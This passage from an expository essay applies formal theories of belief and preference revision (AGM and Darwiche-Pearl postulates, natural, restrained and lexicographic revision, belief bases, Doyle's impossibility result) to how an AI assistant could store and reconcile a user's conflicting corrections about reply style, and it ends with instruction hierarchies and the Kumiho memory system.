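The paper's remedy is to forbid ties in importance, so that revising a complete ranking always produces another complete ranking. This works for a single new comparison, since swapping two pieces of a ranking gives another ranking. The guarantee does not always hold for several comparisons at once. If the ranking is again 1, 2, 3, 4, with importance decreasing from 1>2 to 3>4, and the user asks for 3>1 and 4>2 together, the procedure accepts 1>2, rejects 2>3 and accepts 3>4. Prose is now first and lists are last, but the result does not determine whether tables or charts come second. A system could avoid this gap by processing the comparisons one at a time, though the result may then depend on their order.

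A complete ranking also hides which comparisons the user actually made. In the ranking 3, 1, 2, 4, options 2 and 4 are adjacent and so count as directly compared, although she never compared lists with charts. "Prose over charts", which she did state, counts as a mere consequence. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives a case where the difference matters. In a version about formats, a user says "tables over lists" and "lists over prose", then reverses the second and later the first. If the assistant stored only the comparisons she stated, it ends with prose over lists over tables and no conflict. If it had also stored "tables over prose" as a separate preference, it must now give up either that or "prose over lists", which she stated outright.

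### Changes of taste

Haret and Wallner leave the cause of the change open and accept the input as given. Sven Ove Hansson's 1995 model deals with preferences that change without any change in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better. Corrections such as "I've gone off bullet points" are of this kind. The model also covers dropping a preference without reversing it ("I don't mind which") and adding or removing an option, as when the assistant gains a new chart tool.

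In Hansson's model, the revised preferences must make the new preference sentence true and otherwise stay as similar as possible to the old ones. Grüne-Yanoff measures similarity by the number of pairwise comparisons that change. If there are four options and the input ranks the third above the first, twelve complete rankings satisfy the input, and two of them tie for closest to the original. Haret and Wallner's procedure chooses between the same two.

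The methods diverge on longer cycles. If the user says "charts over tables", at least three pairs must change, and three rankings achieve this minimum: 4, 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 4, 1; and 2, 4, 1, 3. Haret and Wallner's procedure can return the first two but never the third. If 2>3 is the least important link, it can also return 3, 4, 1, 2, which changes four pairs. By "minimal change" they mean that no comparison is dropped to keep a less important one, even if this reverses more pairs than necessary.

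Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons to preserve old preferences: revising them takes effort, they store the results of past reasoning whose details a person may have forgotten, and long-term plans need stability. The first reason matters little when software does the revising. The second applies well to an assistant, since a user may no longer remember why she wanted tables before lists but probably had a reason.

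A good reason can also justify a larger change. In one of Grüne-Yanoff's examples, someone prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi food and Bangladeshi to Chinese, then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, she may have reason to put Chinese above both. The ranking Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan reverses all three pairs, so Hansson's measure rules it out, and Haret and Wallner exclude it because it contains comparisons that neither the old ranking nor the new input supports. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Hansson's model can't easily express a rule like "if this comparison changes, that one must change too".

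### Changes of belief, and commands

Sometimes a preference changes because the person has learned something. Lang and van der Torre (2008), in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, describe someone who wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants it. This changes her view of which situations are likely, but not her ranking of complete situations, in which eating fresh sushi comes first, not eating second, and eating bad sushi last.

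Their model therefore has two orderings, one by plausibility and one by preference. New information revises only the plausibility ordering. To compare eating with not eating, one version of the model takes the most plausible situations of each kind and compares them by preference. Before the news, the most plausible way of eating sushi involves fresh fish, so eating ranks above not eating, and afterwards it ranks below.

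This fits corrections that come with a reason, such as "use prose, my phone cuts off tables". The user still ranks a readable table above prose, and prose above a table she can't read. If she later mentions that she is back at her desk, the assistant can return to tables without a new correction. An assistant that had recorded a change of taste would keep writing prose. Lang and van der Torre also identify conditions under which learning something one already expected leaves preferences unchanged. When those conditions hold, a reversal that doesn't follow surprising news suggests a change of taste.

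Richard Bradley's Bayesian model allows both causes. It gives each prospect a probability and a desirability. When only tastes change, and the desirability v of some alternatives Aᵢ moves to v\*, the desirability of any prospect X becomes

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σ (v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)) · p(Aᵢ|X)

If tables lose 3 points and 80% of monthly reports contain one, monthly reports lose 2.4 points. The formula helps work out how one correction affects related tasks. But as Grüne-Yanoff points out, it doesn't help with a correction that gives only an order, such as "prose over tables", because someone must first assign new numbers to prose and tables, and those numbers already determine how each ranks against lists.

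A correction can also be a command, which needn't reflect any change in the user's tastes or beliefs. Van Benthem and Liu, in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, treat commands and suggestions as operations on the ordering of possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* defines two such operations. The stronger one, radical upgrade, puts every situation that satisfies the request above every one that doesn't, and keeps the order within each group. A suggestion only deletes the comparisons that favour a situation where the request fails over one where it is satisfied.

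Suppose an assistant ranks formats from best to worst as table, list, prose, chart, and the user asks for "words only", which lists and prose satisfy. If the assistant treats this as a command, it moves lists and prose to the top, and the ranking becomes list, prose, table, chart. If it treats this as a suggestion, it drops its preference for tables over lists and prose but doesn't adopt the opposite preference, so it has no reason to avoid tables either. The command version suits requests like "never send me tables", and the suggestion version suits "you could try lists sometimes".

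### Where the importance ranking comes from

Haret and Wallner's procedure depends on an importance ranking that no user supplies, and their theorem, like AGM's, doesn't determine which one a designer should choose. The 2021 paper includes two rankings as a proof of concept. The first makes all direct comparisons equally important, so the procedure drops every one that lies on a cycle, which is all nine in the ten-option case. The second makes comparisons nearer the top more important. For a single new comparison, this ranking always moves the promoted option to just above its rival and leaves the others in order. This is a reasonable default, but it treats "table over list" as more important than "list over prose" only because tables ranked first.

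In the streaming example, Haret and Wallner interpret importance as strength of preference. If the service settles on the order comedy, arthouse, biopic, the user must prefer arthouse to biopic more strongly than biopic to comedy. But this infers the strength of each preference from the revision, and the service needs that information before it revises the ranking. It might estimate the strengths from what the user watches, which turns the problem into one of statistical evidence.

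The theorem's proof contains a method for comparing the importance of two preferences, such as 1>2 and 3>4. One revises the ranking by 2>3 and 4>1 together. The new ranking can keep only one of the original two preferences, and the one it keeps is the more important. This is hopeless as a question to a person, who would have to answer something like, "If you liked lists better than prose and charts better than tables, would you still want tables before lists, or prose before charts?"

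Reasons are probably easier to obtain. The *Preference Logic* entry describes models that derive the ranking of options from a ranked list of desirable properties. Someone looking for a flat, for instance, may care first about price, then quality, then neighbourhood. Given a user's priorities for presenting figures, such as readability on a phone first and compactness second, the assistant can work out where lists belong in the ranking. Someone still has to rank the properties, but a few properties may settle many comparisons between options.

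When the assistant has no reasons to guide its choice, it can ask the user about the specific conflict. After "I'd rather have prose than a table", the only open question is where lists rank. The procedure allows them to come first or last of the three. The user may well answer "in between". Haret and Wallner's rules would never produce that order unprompted, but they allow it once she has stated it.

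## Rules for long sequences of corrections

The eight AGM postulates describe a single revision, and they constrain a second one only if the two messages are compatible. If a user sends p and then q, and q is consistent with K∗p, the postulates imply that K∗p∗q = K∗(p∧q), so the two messages have the same effect as one message containing both. Friedman and Halpern (1999) point out in *Belief Revision* that any theory that extends AGM inherits this result. If q contradicts K∗p, as it does whenever two corrections conflict, AGM does not constrain where the sequence ends, as Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) note in *When is an example a counterexample?*

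The belief set alone can't determine how an assistant should handle a long sequence of corrections. Suppose one user asks an assistant for worked steps (w), and another user asks a second assistant for steps in short replies but not in long ones. Both users then ask for short replies (s), so both assistants have the same belief set, Cn({s, w}). If both users then write "not short", the first should get long replies with steps, and the second should get long replies without them. A rule that depends only on the belief set can't produce both results.

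The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn raised this objection in 1988. *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* (2013) summarises it as follows. The result of a revision depends partly on preferences among statements one doesn't believe, so a theory of repeated revision must also determine the new ranking of situations. A system for long sequences of corrections therefore has to revise a plausibility ordering, such as Grove's spheres, of all ways of behaving. The belief set is whatever holds in all the most plausible ways.

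### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl (1997) proposed four more postulates in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* because AGM was too weak to preserve conditional beliefs, which are beliefs a model would hold after a certain message. In the table, K is a belief set together with its ordering, and a "p-way" is a way of behaving in which p holds.

| | In symbols | Condition on the ordering | For corrections |
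|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then K∗p∗q = K∗q | The order among p-ways stays the same. | "Under 50 words" makes an earlier "under 100 words" redundant. |
| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then K∗p∗q = K∗q | The order among ¬p-ways stays the same. | "Not short" cancels a "short" that came just before it. |
| C3 | If p ∈ K∗q, then p ∈ K∗p∗q | A p-way that ranks above a ¬p-way stays above it. | If a message would have led to worked steps anyway, asking for them first can't prevent it. |
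| C4 | If ¬p ∉ K∗q, then ¬p ∉ K∗p∗q | A p-way that ranks at least as high as a ¬p-way doesn't fall below it. | Asking for worked steps can't be what causes a later message to rule them out. |

Together they allow the p-ways to rise relative to the ¬p-ways but preserve the order within each group. They do not specify how far the p-ways rise.

Of the four, only C2 protects old commitments from being forgotten. *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) proves that full meet revision, which discards all earlier beliefs when a new one conflicts with them, satisfies C1, C3 and C4 but violates C2. Suppose a user asks for British spelling, then says "short" and then "not short". Full meet revision keeps only "not short". C2 requires the same result as if the user had never said "short", so British spelling stays.

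### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

The three best-known operators that satisfy these postulates all move the best p-ways to the top, as AGM requires. They treat the rest of the ordering differently:

- **Natural revision**, which Craig Boutilier introduced, leaves the rest as it was.
- **Restrained revision**, which Booth and Meyer (2006) introduce in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, also keeps every existing difference in rank, but where a p-way and a ¬p-way are tied, it puts the p-way first.
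- **Lexicographic revision**, which Abhaya Nayak introduced, is the radical upgrade that van Benthem and Liu use for commands, so it puts every p-way above every ¬p-way. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) uses it to describe learning.

Chandler and Booth (2019), in *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity*, prove that only these three operators satisfy C1 to C4 and three further conditions. The further conditions require the new order of any two ways, unless either moves to the top, to depend only on their old order and on whether p holds in each. They also require the operator to ignore how the ways are labelled.

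To compare the operators, suppose a system starts with all four ways of behaving tied. The user asks for short replies (s), then for worked steps (w), and then says either "not short" or "not both". In the table, > means "ranks above" and = means "is tied with".

| Message | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | all tied | all tied | all tied |
| 1. "short" | both = s only > w only = neither | both = s only > w only = neither | both = s only > w only = neither |
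| 2. "worked steps" | both > s only > w only = neither | both > s only > w only > neither | both > w only > s only > neither |
| 3. "not short" | w only = neither > both > s only | w only > both > s only > neither | w only > neither > both > s only |
| or 3. "not both" | s only > both > w only = neither | s only > both > w only > neither | w only > s only > neither > both |

The first message has the same effect under natural, restrained and lexicographic revision. The second moves "both" to the top under all three, so the systems have the same belief set and reply in the same way. But natural revision leaves "w only" and "neither" tied, restrained revision puts "w only" ahead of "neither", and lexicographic revision puts "w only" ahead of "neither" and "s only".

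If the third message is "not short", natural revision leaves it open whether replies show worked steps, so it loses a request that the user never withdrew. Restrained and lexicographic revision keep that request. If the third message is "not both", natural and restrained revision keep the older request for short replies, while lexicographic revision keeps the newer request for worked steps.

### Why the last message but one should count

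Natural revision can be defined by adding one rule to AGM: if K∗p contains ¬q, then K∗p∗q = K∗q. Any message that conflicts with the current state therefore erases the effect of the message just before it, even if the two are unrelated. Booth and Meyer quote Hans Rott's complaint that the second-to-last input "is treated with utter disrespect".

In Darwiche and Pearl's counterexample to natural revision, an animal looks like a bird and, as it comes closer, turns out to be red. An expert then establishes that it isn't a bird. Natural revision gives up the belief that the animal is red, even though the expert's finding is no reason to doubt its colour. The corrections "short", "worked steps", "not short" form the same kind of sequence.

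Booth and Meyer turn this objection into a general postulate, which they call P:

If ¬p ∉ K∗q, then p ∈ K∗p∗q

Under P, if q alone would have left p possible, then p should survive when it comes just before q. In our example, "not short" alone leaves worked steps possible, so a request for steps made just before it should survive. In terms of the ordering, a p-way that ranks at least as high as a ¬p-way must rank strictly above it after revision by p. P implies both C3 and C4.

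Jin and Thielscher separately proposed the same condition, which they called independence. They argue that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow a system to treat unrelated information as dependent. Someone who sees that the animal is red should also accept that it would be red even if it weren't a bird, but C1 to C4 don't guarantee this. Similarly, a request for worked steps normally applies even if replies later become longer.

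Booth and Meyer call an operator admissible if it satisfies AGM, C1, C2 and P. They also strengthen the AGM condition on wording by requiring equivalent messages to produce the same ordering as well as the same belief set. Darwiche and Pearl's version allows the orderings to differ after equivalent messages, such as "short" and "not long" in a system that treats these as the same. The user would then notice no difference until her next correction.

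Among operators that satisfy the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, natural revision is the most conservative, meaning that it changes the relative positions of as few situations as possible. Lexicographic revision is the least conservative. Natural revision is not admissible because it violates P. Among admissible operators, restrained revision is the most conservative and lexicographic revision is still the least.

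### Repetition and ranking functions

Restrained revision can ignore repeated requests. After "short" and "worked steps", its ordering has no ties left to break, and its top-ranked option already includes worked steps. Asking for steps ten more times changes nothing, and "not both" will still remove them. Lexicographic revision has the opposite weakness, because it would let a single later reminder to be short outweigh ten requests for worked steps.

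Spohn's ranking functions can take repetition into account. They give each situation a number for how implausible it is, with 0 for the most plausible. Darwiche and Pearl's own operator is a simple version. When p arrives, it subtracts the same amount from every p-way, so that the best one has rank 0, and adds 1 to every ¬p-way. If all four ways start at 0, the ranks develop as follows:

| Message | both | s only | w only | neither |
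|---|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "worked steps" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "worked steps" again | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If "not both" arrives after the second message, the two requests are tied, and the system concludes that exactly one of them applies. If it arrives after the third, the system concludes that the request for worked steps applies. This operator is also admissible, but adding 1 for each message is the designer's choice. Spohn's more general version lets each message have its own strength, but someone must supply those strengths.

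### Should an older request ever win?

Booth and Meyer show that restrained and lexicographic revision differ only in when they discard the first of two messages. Given p and then q, each operator either combines them, so that K∗p∗q = K∗(p∧q), or discards p, so that K∗p∗q = K∗q. Lexicographic revision discards p only if p and q contradict each other logically. Restrained revision also discards p if the two "counteract" each other given what came before, meaning that K∗p contains ¬q and K∗q contains ¬p.

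This explains the result for "not both". Once the user has asked for short replies, adding worked steps gives short replies with steps, which contradicts "not both". Revising by "not both" instead gives short replies without steps, which contradicts the request for steps. Because the two messages counteract each other, restrained revision ignores the request for steps. Lexicographic revision combines them, because a long reply with steps satisfies both messages.

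Lexicographic revision can give badly wrong results when a user gives conditional instructions. Suppose she asks for short replies, then says that short replies should end with an offer to explain more, and later says "stop ending with offers". The last two messages together imply that replies are not short. Lexicographic revision accepts both because they are newer, so the assistant starts writing long replies, although she never objected to short ones. Restrained revision keeps replies short and drops the instruction to end them with an offer.

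Booth and Meyer's own example has the same form. Visitors to a wildlife park see that a distant creature is red. Someone with local knowledge tells them that, since it is red, it must be a bird, but when it comes closer it clearly isn't one. They should still believe it is red, as restrained revision requires. But if the creature only seemed red, and the speaker was an expert on birds, it is more reasonable to conclude that it isn't red. The formulas are identical in the two cases, so no rule that uses only the formulas can give the right result in both.

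Restrained revision protects early corrections. If no single later message contradicts K, everything in K survives the whole sequence. This protection can be excessive. In another of Booth and Meyer's examples, a teacher believes that one of the boys in a class won a competition. The boys come in one after another, and each says that either he or one of the girls won. If the teacher accepts all this testimony, the sensible conclusion is that a girl won, and lexicographic revision gives this result. Restrained revision keeps the belief that a boy won and gives the result that it was the last boy interviewed.

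Darwiche and Pearl used a murder case to defend favoring newer information. Investigators believe that exactly one of John and Mary is guilty, then get persuasive evidence first against John and later against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl hold that the investigators should now believe both are guilty, which is the lexicographic result. Under restrained revision, they would believe only Mary is guilty. But Darwiche and Pearl's intuition seems specific to evidence. If a user says "short or with worked steps, never both", then asks for short replies and later for worked steps, she has probably switched from one to the other. The restrained result, steps without brevity, is better here.

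### Objections to the second postulate

In *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, Chandler and Booth (2025) regard C1, C3 and C4 as fairly uncontroversial, but report a counterexample to C2 from Konieczny and Pino Pérez. Someone who knows nothing about a circuit learns that its adder and multiplier both work, and later learns that the multiplier doesn't. They should still believe that the adder works, but "the multiplier doesn't work" contradicts "both work", so under C2 the later information cancels the earlier information entirely.

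The same thing can happen with ordinary corrections. Suppose a new user writes "keep it short and use British spelling", and then "actually, not short". Since natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all satisfy C2, all three drop the British spelling. If she had sent the two requests in her first message separately, restrained and lexicographic revision would have kept it.

One response is to weaken C2. Chopra and colleagues propose that a message should cancel the previous one only if the two are exact negations of each other: K∗¬p∗p = K∗p. "Not short" is not the negation of "short and British", so the weaker rule doesn't apply to that pair. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* connects the idea behind C2 to the Recovery postulate for contraction. Both require that reversing a change restore more than one might want.

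Delgrande and Jin instead keep C2 and change the input. They treat "short" and "British spelling" as a set of two sentences rather than one sentence joined by "and". The immediate result is the same, but a later message can overturn one without affecting the other. Chandler and Booth find this plausible because the usual argument for C2 is that a contrary message should undo the one before it, and here the later message is contrary to only part of the earlier one. An assistant using this approach would split each message into separate requests before revising, though it would still have to decide which requests are separate.

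Robert Stalnaker doubts that any general rule can make such decisions. Pacuit and colleagues discuss his example, in which someone hears reports about two coins in closed boxes:

1. Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert reports that coin 2 shows heads.
2. Carla and Dora, who are more reliable, report that coin 1 and coin 2 show tails.
3. Elmer, who is the most reliable, reports that coin 1 shows heads.

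Elmer's report concerns only coin 1, so one would expect the listener to keep believing Dora's report that coin 2 shows tails. But "coin 1 shows heads" contradicts "both show tails", so C2 cancels the second pair of reports and restores the first. The listener then returns to believing Bert's report that coin 2 shows heads, even though Dora had already overruled it. Stalnaker concludes that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without information about the sources and how they are related.

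Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example is incomplete, and that C2 is right or wrong depending on how one completes it. They model the reports with probabilities. Let γ be a small number, and suppose that the odds of a false report are γ in the first round, γ² in the second and γ³ in the third. If Elmer is right, there are two main possibilities:

- Coin 2 shows tails, so Bert and Carla were wrong, which has odds of γ × γ² = γ³.
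- Coin 2 shows heads, so Carla and Dora were wrong, which has odds of γ² × γ² = γ⁴.

Since γ is small, γ³ is much larger than γ⁴, so tails is more likely. This assumes that errors are independent. If reports from the same round tend to be wrong together, Carla's error is also a reason to doubt Dora, and heads can become more likely, as C2 requires. Pacuit and colleagues make γ infinitely small, which turns these probabilities into revisions that satisfy the AGM postulates.

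This shows that AGM can accommodate the example, but Pacuit and colleagues concede much of Stalnaker's point. They agree that AGM itself cannot represent independence, and they acknowledge that critics may not accept their model as a theory of change, since it only conditions on reports within a fixed set of probabilities.

A user can create the same ambiguity. She asks for short replies with worked steps in March and long replies without steps in June, then writes "short again, please" in July. If the system treats each message as a single input, C2 brings back the worked steps, which is right if she wants her March style back but wrong if she was only talking about length. The correct result depends on whether she thinks of length and steps as a package, and a ranking of the four combinations of length and steps doesn't record that.

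### Using different operators in one sequence

If the right operator depends on the message, a system could switch between operators. Booth and Meyer conclude that in most cases an agent should not use the same operator every time. Liberatore (2021) illustrates this in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* with a variation on the red bird. A friend tells a hunter about a strange bird in a thicket, and the village postman adds that he saw something red there. The hunter throws stones into the thicket, nothing moves, and he decides that there is no bird and that the two men were joking. He should also stop believing that something red is there, so natural revision gives the right result. A policeman then tells him that hunting red animals is forbidden. This rule holds whatever is in the thicket, so the hunter should revise lexicographically.

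Corrections differ in similar ways. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) describes natural revision as "contingent", because it applies new information only in the situations that currently seem most likely. This suits a remark such as "add the steps here", which depends on the present task. "Always use British spelling" is closer to the policeman's rule and suits lexicographic revision. For a mild preference, a system could use what Liberatore calls refinement, which breaks ties in favour of the new request but never overrides an earlier one. Booth and Meyer prove that restrained revision amounts to refinement followed by natural revision.

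A system that switches between revision operators needs a way to choose between them. Booth and Meyer suggest adding more structure to the belief state, such as a second ordering. But each revision would then have to update that structure too, which requires a further rule, and so on. They conjecture that this regress ends at some level but don't prove it.

Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, develop one form of this extra structure. Each situation has two positions on a scale, and it takes the better one if the new message holds in it and the worse one if not. Once every situation is in position, the system moves the best ones that satisfy the message to the top. If every better position is ahead of every worse one, the result is lexicographic revision. Smaller gaps between the positions give weaker operators, including restrained revision.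 A designer could therefore make a new request strong enough to override some older commitments but not others. Booth and Chandler also doubt that a belief state is just an ordering, since two agents with the same ordering might reasonably respond differently to a sequence of messages.

In practice, a full ordering also soon becomes too large to store, so Liberatore instead stores the sequence of messages and the type of revision for each. He shows that ten operators, including the three above, all reduce to lexicographic revision, refinement and an operation that merges ranks. His algorithm works out what follows from a mixed sequence of revisions without writing down the ordering. It repeatedly checks whether a set of statements is consistent. Each check can be slow in the worst case, but the number of checks grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

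## Keeping corrections on record, with priorities and scope

Liberatore's algorithm stores the sequence of messages to save space. Another approach stores corrections so that the system never has to decide for good which of two conflicting ones to discard. The system keeps each correction as the user gave it, along with its date, source and scope, and decides how to behave only when a request arrives.

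### Repealing a rule

The idea comes from Alchourrón and Makinson's early work on legal codes, where they distinguished three kinds of change (Tamargo et al., 2021). A legislature can add a rule that fits the code (expansion). It can amend the code by adding a rule and rejecting the existing ones that clash with it (revision). Or it can derogate from the code by removing a rule together with whatever implies it (contraction).

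Derogation can leave the code unclear. In *Consistencia mediante jerarquía*, Moreso (2013) describes parents with two rules: no dinner before homework, and no television before dinner. On a child's birthday, the mother allows television without homework. This contradicts what the rules jointly imply, but neither rule on its own. The children can reasonably ask whether they may now eat without doing their homework, or watch television without eating.

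*Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson, 1981) settles such cases with a partial ordering of the code, which ranks some rules above others and leaves some pairs unranked. This ordering is then used to rank the remainders, the largest parts of the code that no longer imply what the legislature repealed. If the rule about dinner before television matters more to the parents, it stays, and the children eat dinner before they watch television.

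A system can also use the same kind of ordering to draw usable conclusions from a code that contradicts itself, without repealing anything. Alchourrón and Makinson call this delivery and show that, for finite inconsistent codes, it is exactly as powerful as repealing the contradiction and then choosing a remainder. The system can therefore leave contradictory corrections on record and resolve them when it reads them, with no loss compared to cleaning up the record first.

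### Three tie-breakers that can disagree

Lawyers traditionally rank conflicting rules in three ways. A later rule overrides an earlier one, a more specific rule overrides a more general one, and a rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority. All three make sense for corrections, but they can conflict.

Suppose a company sets up an assistant in January with the instruction "answer in English". In March an employee tells it, "When I paste a German contract, comment on it in German." In June she writes, "From now on, write everything in French." In July she pastes a German contract. The assistant should comment in English if it ranks the instructions by authority, in German if it ranks them by specificity, and in French if it ranks them by recency.

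Moreso proves that if the highest rules are consistent and the code includes everything its rules imply, no two lower rules can contradict each other. For example, one household rule might require the children to go to bed before ten, while another permits them not to. In classical logic a contradiction implies anything, including a duty to travel to St Petersburg before ten. That duty conflicts with a higher rule against travelling on Saturdays, so the two bedtime rules can't both enter the code, but the higher rule doesn't determine which one to leave out.

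### Belief bases and kernels

Moreso's argument relies on a code that includes all its consequences. A belief base includes only the statements given, and the same change can produce different results in two bases that have the same consequences.

Take again the user who asked for worked steps (w) and the one who asked for steps in short replies but not in long ones (s↔w). Once both have also asked for short replies (s), their belief sets are identical, but their records are not:

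| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Record | s, w | s, s↔w |
| After she retracts s | w | s↔w |
| After she says "not short" | ¬s, w: long replies with steps | ¬s, s↔w: long replies without steps |

The system gives each user what she asked for without needing a plausibility ordering. A belief base also avoids the problem with Recovery, because the record contains "put sources in footnotes" but not the leftover conditional that would bring the footnotes back.

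The drawback is that what a retraction removes depends on how the system divides up messages. If it stores "short, with worked steps" as one entry, retracting the brevity also removes the steps, but they stay if it stores the two requests separately.

Hansson's kernel contraction (1994) is a method for removing statements from a base. A kernel of p is a smallest possible group of entries that together imply p. To stop the base implying p, one removes at least one entry from every kernel:

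B÷p = B \ σ(B ⫫ p)

Here B ⫫ p is the set of kernels, and the incision function σ chooses the entries to remove. When p is a contradiction, removing these entries makes the record consistent.

The three corrections for the six-item meeting (cover every item, at least 50 words per item, under 200 words in total) form a kernel, because they conflict as a group but not in pairs. If the user has also said "under 150 words", that correction forms a second kernel with the first two. Removing "at least 50 words per item" breaks both kernels, whereas breaking them by lifting the cap on total length means removing both limits. "Use British spelling" belongs to neither kernel, so it never has to be removed.

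### Working from a ranked record

Kernels identify the candidates for removal but don't determine which to remove. Gerhard Brewka's preferred subtheories (1989) use priorities for this. The system sorts the corrections into levels T₁, T₂ and so on, with the most important first. It accepts as many corrections from T₁ as can hold together, then as many from T₂ as fit with those, and continues down the levels. For the six-item meeting, with one correction on each level, the result is:

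| Level | Correction | Fits with those already accepted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 200 words | yes | applies |
| 2 | cover every agenda item | yes | applies |
| 3 | at least 50 words per item | no, this would take 300 words | set aside |
| 4 | British spelling | yes | applies |

British spelling survives although it ranks below a correction that fails, which epistemic entrenchment would not guarantee.

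The third correction is still on record. If next week's meeting has only three items, 150 words are enough and all four corrections apply. If the user later drops the length limit, the system returns to longer paragraphs without her having to ask again. A system that had deleted the third correction would get both cases wrong. A correction can stay the same while what it requires varies from one request to the next. Maranhão et al. (2022) likewise distinguish norms from obligations in their formal analysis of legal change.

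If the second and third corrections share a level, there are two preferred subtheories. Both include the length limit and British spelling, but under one the summary covers every item briefly, and under the other it covers up to three items at length. A cautious system would accept only what the two have in common. In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1991) objects that this compromise is usually worse than either option, and that a rational agent may pick one instead. He seems right about the meeting summary, since the user would presumably prefer either version to a summary that is neither complete nor detailed.

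Bernhard Nebel's related method ranks sets of entries by the most important entries on which they differ. Doyle notes that the resulting contraction satisfies all eight AGM contraction postulates, and that the ranking is much easier to construct than an entrenchment ordering because it can ignore logical relations between entries. If there are no ties, the system drops the lowest-ranked entry in any conflict.

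But such a ranking can't account for how many statements are given up. Doyle imagines a system that has 1,001 statements of nearly equal value and must give up either the top one or all the others. Nebel's method keeps the top one and discards the other thousand. A system could similarly give up dozens of small style preferences to keep one correction that ranks only slightly higher.

### Scopes and exceptions

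Sometimes a conflict disappears once each correction has the right scope. The user who said "send messages without asking me" later said "ask me before you write to my mother". If g means "this is a message", m means "this is a message to the user's mother", and a means "the assistant asks first", the corrections are g→¬a and m→a. They conflict whenever m holds.

A simple consistency check would miss this conflict. Two conditional rules with incompatible demands are logically consistent, as Moreso shows for the bedtime rules. Together they imply only that the case they cover never arises, here that the assistant never writes to the mother. The check has to assume m and then look for a contradiction.

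Narrowing the first correction to (g∧¬m)→¬a lets both corrections hold in every case, and the permission still covers messages to everyone else. Storing the exception as a link between the two entries is better than rewriting the first one, because if the user later withdraws the exception, the original permission applies to her mother again, whereas a rewritten rule would leave that case undecided.

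However, a suitable scope can remove almost any conflict, so the absence of conflict is no evidence that the scope is right. When a user says "stop being so formal", a system might limit her old request for formality to letters to clients. This is correct if the system had misunderstood the old request, but wrong if her wishes have changed. *EvoMemState* (2026), a memory design for personal agents, adds a reasoning step for each request because the same memory can serve different purposes in different requests. Whether a memory is valid and how it relates to other memories don't fully determine how it should affect behaviour.

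### Doyle's impossibility result

Any ranked record needs a ranking, and the possible sources are only partial. Doyle lists specificity, recency, long standing, probability and authority. Recency and long standing directly oppose each other, and the rest often don't apply to a given pair. He asks whether some general method could combine such criteria into one ranking of the options, and proposes five conditions for it:

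| Condition | Demand |
|---|---|
| Collective rationality | The method produces a ranking from any set of criteria, even partial ones. |
| Pareto principle | If some criterion puts X above Y and none puts Y above X, then X ranks above Y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two. |
| Nondictatorship | No single criterion always prevails regardless of the others. |
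| Conflict resolution | If some criterion compares X and Y, the final ranking compares them too. |

With more than two options, no method satisfies all five conditions. Doyle takes this theorem from his work with Michael Wellman. It extends Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, with criteria in place of voters. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting method can satisfy the first four conditions when voters have complete rankings.

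The German contract shows how majority voting fails. German beats English by two criteria to one, since the instruction to use German is more specific and more recent, while the instruction to use English has more authority. French ties with English, because the French instruction is more recent and the English one has more authority. French also ties with German, because the French instruction is more recent and the German one is more specific. No ranking fits these results, because if French ties with both German and English, they should also tie with each other.

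One way out is to apply the criteria in a fixed order, such as authority, then specificity, then recency. This makes authority a dictator. Because criteria, unlike voters, have no interests, this isn't unjust, and the only drawback is that the system ignores some relevant information. Doyle accepts that such a method can be formally rational, but objects that fixed orders are inflexible and will probably need continual manual repair. Violating independence is more troublesome, because an option that nobody would choose can then change which of two others wins.

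Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. Doyle objects to this when relevant criteria exist, but an assistant can ask its user about those pairs. The theorem rules out a universal method, but a single user's criteria may be orderly enough to combine.

The rules that developers publish for their models resolve conflicts between instructions mainly by authority. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks root rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines, which developers and users can override. At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build products on the model), and then to users. The order is not strict, since operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against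 users' basic interests. These rankings are little help with one user's corrections, which all have the same authority.

### Kumiho

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies belief bases to a working memory system called Kumiho. Each item in memory has a chain of versions that nobody can alter, and a movable tag marks the current one. The belief base is the content of all tagged versions. When a user who liked warm colours says "I prefer cool tones now", Kumiho creates a new version, links it to the old one as its replacement, and moves the tag. An operator can undo the change by moving the tag back.

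Other links record dependence. If an agent chose an earth-tone palette because the user liked warm colours, Kumiho can follow the link and flag the palette for review. This could also help with the user who left her law firm and no longer wants statutes cited, if someone had recorded the connection between her job and the citations.

To retract a statement, Kumiho removes the tag from every version that contains it, or hides the whole item from searches. Park deliberately rejects Recovery. If one version contains A, B and C, retracting A removes all three from the base, and adding A again brings back only A. Park considers this correct because the old version remains stored and anyone can restore it openly.

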